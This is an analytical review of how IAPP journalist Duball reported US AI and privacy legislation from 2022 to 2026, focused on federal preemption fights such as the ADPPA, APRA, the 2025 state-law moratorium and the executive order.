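California's SB 53 and its ADMT rules have little in common. SB 53 targets disasters that a few very large developers might cause, and it gives ordinary people almost no rights they can exercise themselves. The ADMT rules apply to many businesses that have never built a model, and they address harms as small as one unfair rejection.

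Duball has given more attention to automated decisions than to SB 1047 and SB 53. The 2024 article is an exception. It has seven paragraphs on SB 1047, which was the bigger news that week, and about three, near the end, on the CPPA's drafts. The November 2025 article refers to SB 53 only in passing but has a short passage on the ADMT rules, including a statement against preemption from Tom Kemp, the CPPA's executive director. Duball's 2026 article on Colorado is entirely about automated decisions and does not mention SB 53.

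The IAPP's list of Duball's earlier work supports the same conclusion, since it includes many headlines on the CPPA and none on frontier models. But this is weak evidence, because the list ends only a few months after SB 1047 was introduced.

Much of the difference is probably due to who reads Duball. Many of his readers work for companies that screen job applicants or evaluate customers, and few work for companies that train frontier models. Even so, Duball covered the ADMT rules only occasionally, and Andrews wrote most of the IAPP's coverage of the board's meetings.

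## How has Duball reported federal bills and the attempts to override state AI laws?

The federal proposals Duball has covered differ mainly in what they offered people in return for losing their state's law. The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024 offered a set of national rights, but the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws offered nothing, which was the basis of most of the objections Duball reported.

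### The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) advanced further in Congress than any earlier comprehensive privacy bill. Duball reported in IAPP's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act heads for US House floor* that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53–2 in July 2022. The bill would have displaced most state privacy laws, which caused the only serious argument of the session.

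Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, proposed making the bill a "federal floor", so that states could add rights to the national ones. The committee's version mostly barred states from doing so. Members rejected Eshoo's amendment 48–8. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who chaired the committee, said the amendment would undo a compromise between the parties and that no state had a law as strong as the bill. On 1 September Nancy Pelosi, the House speaker and also a Californian, refused to hold a vote on the committee's version, according to IAPP's *Reviewing the House committee changes to the proposed American Data Privacy*. Duball, as quoted by the blog thenexus.today, wrote then that the bill's chances depended on an agreement "to soften preemption". Negotiators never reached one, and the bill did not pass.

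That autumn, in *State views on proposed ADPPA preemption come into focus*, Duball asked legislators outside California about the proposed preemption. Reuven Carlyle, a Washington state senator whose failed bill became the model for four other states' laws, found the ADPPA stronger than he had expected, but he didn't trust Congress to update it for "a decade or generation". James Maroney, who sponsored Connecticut's privacy law, considered a compromise in which preemption would expire after some years. He thought ten years would be too long, and perhaps even five.

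Collin Walke, then an Oklahoma legislator, saw no point in creating uniform rules only to let them lapse, and preferred a federal minimum that states could exceed. But he didn't want California to hold up the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), because it would have given some data privacy rights to about four million Oklahomans who had none.

Duball said little about the ADPPA's provisions on algorithms. According to JD Supra's *Federal privacy legislation*, the bill would have barred most companies from using data to discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics and required large data holders to assess their algorithms' impact. Duball's July article mentions neither provision, and the autumn article mentions the assessments once, because Maroney hoped to borrow them for Connecticut. Two years later, similar duties were central to Colorado's first AI act.

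The next attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), appeared in April 2024. In *A window into proposed APRA from lead US Senate drafter*, Duball reported a talk by Shannon Smith, the Senate lawyer who had negotiated it. Smith said the two sides had found "a place of balance" on preemption. She responded to California's objections by saying the bill would let the CPPA enforce the federal act. Duball did not point out that this answered only part of the objection, since California wanted to keep its law as well as its agency. According to an editor's note, the IAPP later changed the article to describe more accurately what the bill would preempt.

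APRA's preemption was broader than the ADPPA's in one respect. The ADPPA, a 2022 bill, spared Illinois' law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. The May 2024 draft of APRA would have overridden that law, according to IAPP's *Proposed American Privacy Rights Act clears US House subcommittee*, which has no Duball byline.

At first Duball again gave the algorithm provisions little space. *US House subcommittee kicks off draft American Privacy Rights Act consideration* has only one sentence on them, after Pallone's doubt that the draft reflected what lawmakers had learned about AI. By July they had become central. In *US Senate committee's AI hearing reaffirms proposed APRA divide*, Duball reported that House negotiators had removed the provisions on civil rights and algorithms to attract more support. But the removal increased opposition, and the committee cancelled its vote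 at the last minute. Zweifel-Keegan's June 2024 column explains part of the reaction, noting that civil society groups had prized this section since the ADPPA.

In July, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, attacked APRA for "algorithmic regulations under the guise of civil rights", although the latest House draft no longer contained them. By cutting the provisions, the bill's supporters lost allies without winning over Cruz, who led the push for a moratorium a year later.

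### Senate hearings on AI in 2023

Between the two privacy bills, senators began to discuss regulating AI directly. Duball covered a May 2023 hearing in IAPP's *US Senate hearing showcases consensus for AI guardrails*. There was consensus that Congress should make rules, but the witnesses disagreed about what the rules should cover. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed licenses and tests for models above a certain level of capability. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She contrasted a chatbot that recommends restaurants with a system that makes decisions about credit, housing or employment, and called for impact assessments that included tests for bias.

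States later tried both approaches. California's frontier bills cover companies largely based on the size of their models, as Altman's proposal would have, but they don't require licenses. Colorado's 2024 act resembled the approach Montgomery described.

In June 2023, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer announced a framework for AI legislation and a series of "insight forums" with experts. He said the work would not take years. Duball called this "arguably the most comprehensive plan yet" in IAPP's *Schumer outlines comprehensive US blueprint for AI regulation*. That description was generous, since the plan consisted of broad goals and a schedule of discussions.

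In *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation*, Duball and LaCasse reported in September on a more specific proposal from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. The proposal included licenses for high-risk AI development, an independent oversight body, watermarks on AI-generated content and liability for developers whose products cause harm. They also quoted Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas, who found it "a bit annoying" to be discussing AI when Congress had not yet passed a privacy law.

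None of these three articles discusses whether a federal AI law should override state ones, which is reasonable because no state had yet passed a law regulating AI across industries. The hearings did not lead to a general federal law, and by 2025 state legislators were citing Congress's inaction as their main reason for acting themselves.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Duball's June article for the IAPP describes how the Senate softened the ban, calling it a "temporary pause" and making it a condition of federal broadband money. A state could in theory keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up the funds.

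States' freedom to make that choice depended on how much money was at stake, which nobody seemed to know. Duball cited a *Politico* report that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, had asked the Commerce Committee to clarify the amount. A state that refused might lose access to the entire USD 42 billion fund or only to a USD 500 million allocation. Split evenly among fifty states, that is USD 840 million or USD 10 million each. Many states might have given up the smaller amount to keep their laws, but few could easily have given up the larger. Duball noted that the USD 42 billion figure would probably add to the opposition among Senate Republicans.

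Tom Kemp, the head of the CPPA, told Duball there was "nothing to fall back on", because the moratorium would remove existing rights without adding federal ones. Kemp wanted a high national floor that states could exceed. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican legislator in Texas, which had just passed its own AI law, made a similar point. He doubted that Congress could pass something so technical soon, and said it was "quite a ways away" from protecting his constituents.

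Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, distinguished harmonizing the states' rules from suspending them. She said the moratorium could be a ten-year "free pass". Walke called it "astounding" that the federal government would stop states from acting on important issues when it was unwilling to act itself.

Walke's objection to the moratorium is consistent with his willingness in 2022 to accept federal preemption. The ADPPA would have given Oklahomans rights they lacked. The moratorium would only have stopped their legislature from creating any that restricted AI. Duball had reported Walke's earlier view himself, but this article doesn't mention it. Including the comparison would have made the objection much clearer.

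Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, said at an IAPP event that companies found the patchwork of privacy laws "manageable" because the laws share concepts, but he doubted that AI laws would converge in the same way. He pointed to more than 1,000 AI bills proposed in six months, some of which raised national security questions, and said that a patchwork of rules for frontier AI would be "really damaging".

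The number of bills is weak evidence, because most bills fail. His point about frontier models is stronger, since a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, but it supports a much narrower measure than the one before the Senate. The moratorium also threatened rules that don't require anyone to retrain a frontier model, such as a rule on how an employer in Denver screens applicants.

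None of the six people quoted in the article, including Rossen, endorses the moratorium. Duball paraphrases Cruz's case for it in one sentence about American leadership in innovation. He also writes, without attribution, that Congress was "focused on AI's potential" while states kept consumer safety "front and center", which is how the states themselves described the dispute. The moratorium's supporters would have said that they were protecting consumers from losing useful products, but nobody in the article makes that argument.

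### Could the moratorium have blocked a privacy law?

Steve Elkins told Duball that the moratorium would clearly pause Minnesota's laws on election deepfakes and revenge porn. It was less clear whether it would pause the privacy law Elkins wrote, due to take effect on 31 July 2025, because that law's profiling rules never mention AI.

Suppose two landlords in Minneapolis use software to score prospective tenants. One uses a regression, which multiplies a few facts such as income and past evictions by fixed weights and adds the results. The other uses a neural network trained on thousands of past tenancies. Minnesota's profiling rules would apply to both landlords in the same way, since both use automated predictions to make a decision about housing.

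Under the moratorium, a court would have had to decide which of the two was using AI. If only the neural network counted, tenants would keep their protection against the simpler program but lose it against the one that is harder to understand, and a landlord could escape the rules by buying more complicated software. If both counted, the moratorium would also block rules on ordinary statistics, including the profiling rules in many other states' privacy laws. Elkins added that neural networks vary in transparency, so a court could not solve the problem by drawing the line at neural networks.

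Walke doubted that companies would bother to challenge the privacy laws and expected any lawsuits to come from states with a large technology industry.

His prediction about companies' behavior may well have been right, but the tenants would still have been unprotected. A company doesn't have to go to court first to benefit from a ban on enforcement. The second landlord could have waited for Minnesota's attorney general to bring a case and then used the moratorium as a defense. The attorney general, knowing this, might never have brought one.

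No court had to settle the question. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

### The leaked executive order

Four months later the White House tried a route that did not need Congress. On 19 November 2025 the IAPP reviewed a leaked draft of an executive order, and Duball set out what it would have each agency do:

- The Justice Department would create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
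- The Commerce Department would have 90 days to help identify which laws to target, and would set conditions on states' broadband funding.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national standard for what AI developers must report and disclose.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would write a policy statement on how the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state deception laws that apply to AI.

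The broadband condition came from the failed moratorium. Other agencies would also review their discretionary grants. A state could stay eligible by passing no AI laws, or by signing a "binding agreement" not to enforce any it had in a year when it sought funding.

Danielle Davis of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a think tank, made the main legal objection. The Justice Department normally argues preemption when Congress has set a clear federal standard. Congress had not set one here, and Davis said the department would be "using litigation to create one".

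This objection is strong against a claim of preemption, which requires a federal rule that conflicts with the state law. It also helps explain the roles of the FCC and FTC, since a new federal standard or policy statement would give the department something to cite. But under the draft, the task force would also challenge laws that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce". Courts can strike down a state law for burdening trade between states even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Duball's article doesn't separate the two arguments, so readers can't tell that Davis's objection applies mainly to preemption.

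Alexei Klestoff, a lawyer at the firm ZwillGen, said the draft barely explained its claim that state laws required "false results" and "deceptive conduct." Klestoff also called the order for an FTC policy statement "unusual" and knew of no precedent for it.

When the Justice Department later intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, it partly avoided Davis's objection, because its discrimination claim doesn't depend on a federal AI statute.

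### What Trump signed, and what his support changed

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. It kept the threat to withhold federal funds. It also kept the task force, as Potomac Law's *White House AI Recommendations Signal Shift Toward Federal Preemption and Enforcement* (2026) confirms, and told two White House advisers to prepare legislation that would preempt state AI laws. According to DC Journal's *AI regulatory governance in 2026*, the legislation was to exempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' purchases of AI.

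Duball's account of the draft mentions neither the legislation nor any exemptions. The exemptions were narrower than they sound, because they limited what the White House would ask Congress to preempt but did not by themselves stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. Duball does not appear to have written a separate article on the signed order, so readers who relied on his reporting would know only about the draft.

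Trump had not commented directly in public on the first moratorium, but on 18 November he posted that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Republicans in Congress were then considering adding a moratorium to the annual defense bill. In the November article, Duball suggested that Trump's open support "could influence prior detractors to fall in line".

The article's own evidence suggested otherwise. Two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had already opposed the new push, and Hawley hinted that industry lobbying was behind it. Congress then left the moratorium out of the defense bill. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), the White House was directly pressuring Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah in 2026, which suggests that the president's endorsement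 had not been enough.

Duball described the Democrats more accurately, calling them a "firm no" on preemption, "especially if it is not negotiated into a bipartisan federal law". In June 2026 several House Democrats backed a negotiated, bipartisan federal bill that included preemption.

### Federal proposals in 2026

Duball's 2026 reporting touches on preemption only briefly. *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*, from about May 2026, covers the GUARD Act, Hawley's bill to bar under-18s from using AI companions (chatbots designed to act as friends or partners). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously. Duball reports that it would let states apply their own laws if these are "at least as protective" as the federal one, the kind of floor that Eshoo failed to win for privacy in 2022. He does not connect this clause with the wider fight over preemption.

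The main federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in draft on 4 June. Zweifel-Keegan covered it for the IAPP in an opinion column. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026), the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but leave alone generally applicable laws and rules on how organizations deploy AI. On that reading, SB 53 would be at risk, while most of Colorado's new act and California's ADMT rules would survive. The American Civil Liberties Union reads the draft more broadly and fears it would also block privacy and antidiscrimination rules for developers.

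*White House AI framework stakes out national policy position* (Proskauer, 2026) reports that the White House asked Congress to pass a national AI framework by the end of the year. In June, the White House was offering to support federal online safety bills in exchange for preemption of state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). By early December, Congress had not passed the framework, and Democrats had won the midterm elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state AI laws to outlast the change of control in January 2027 but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.
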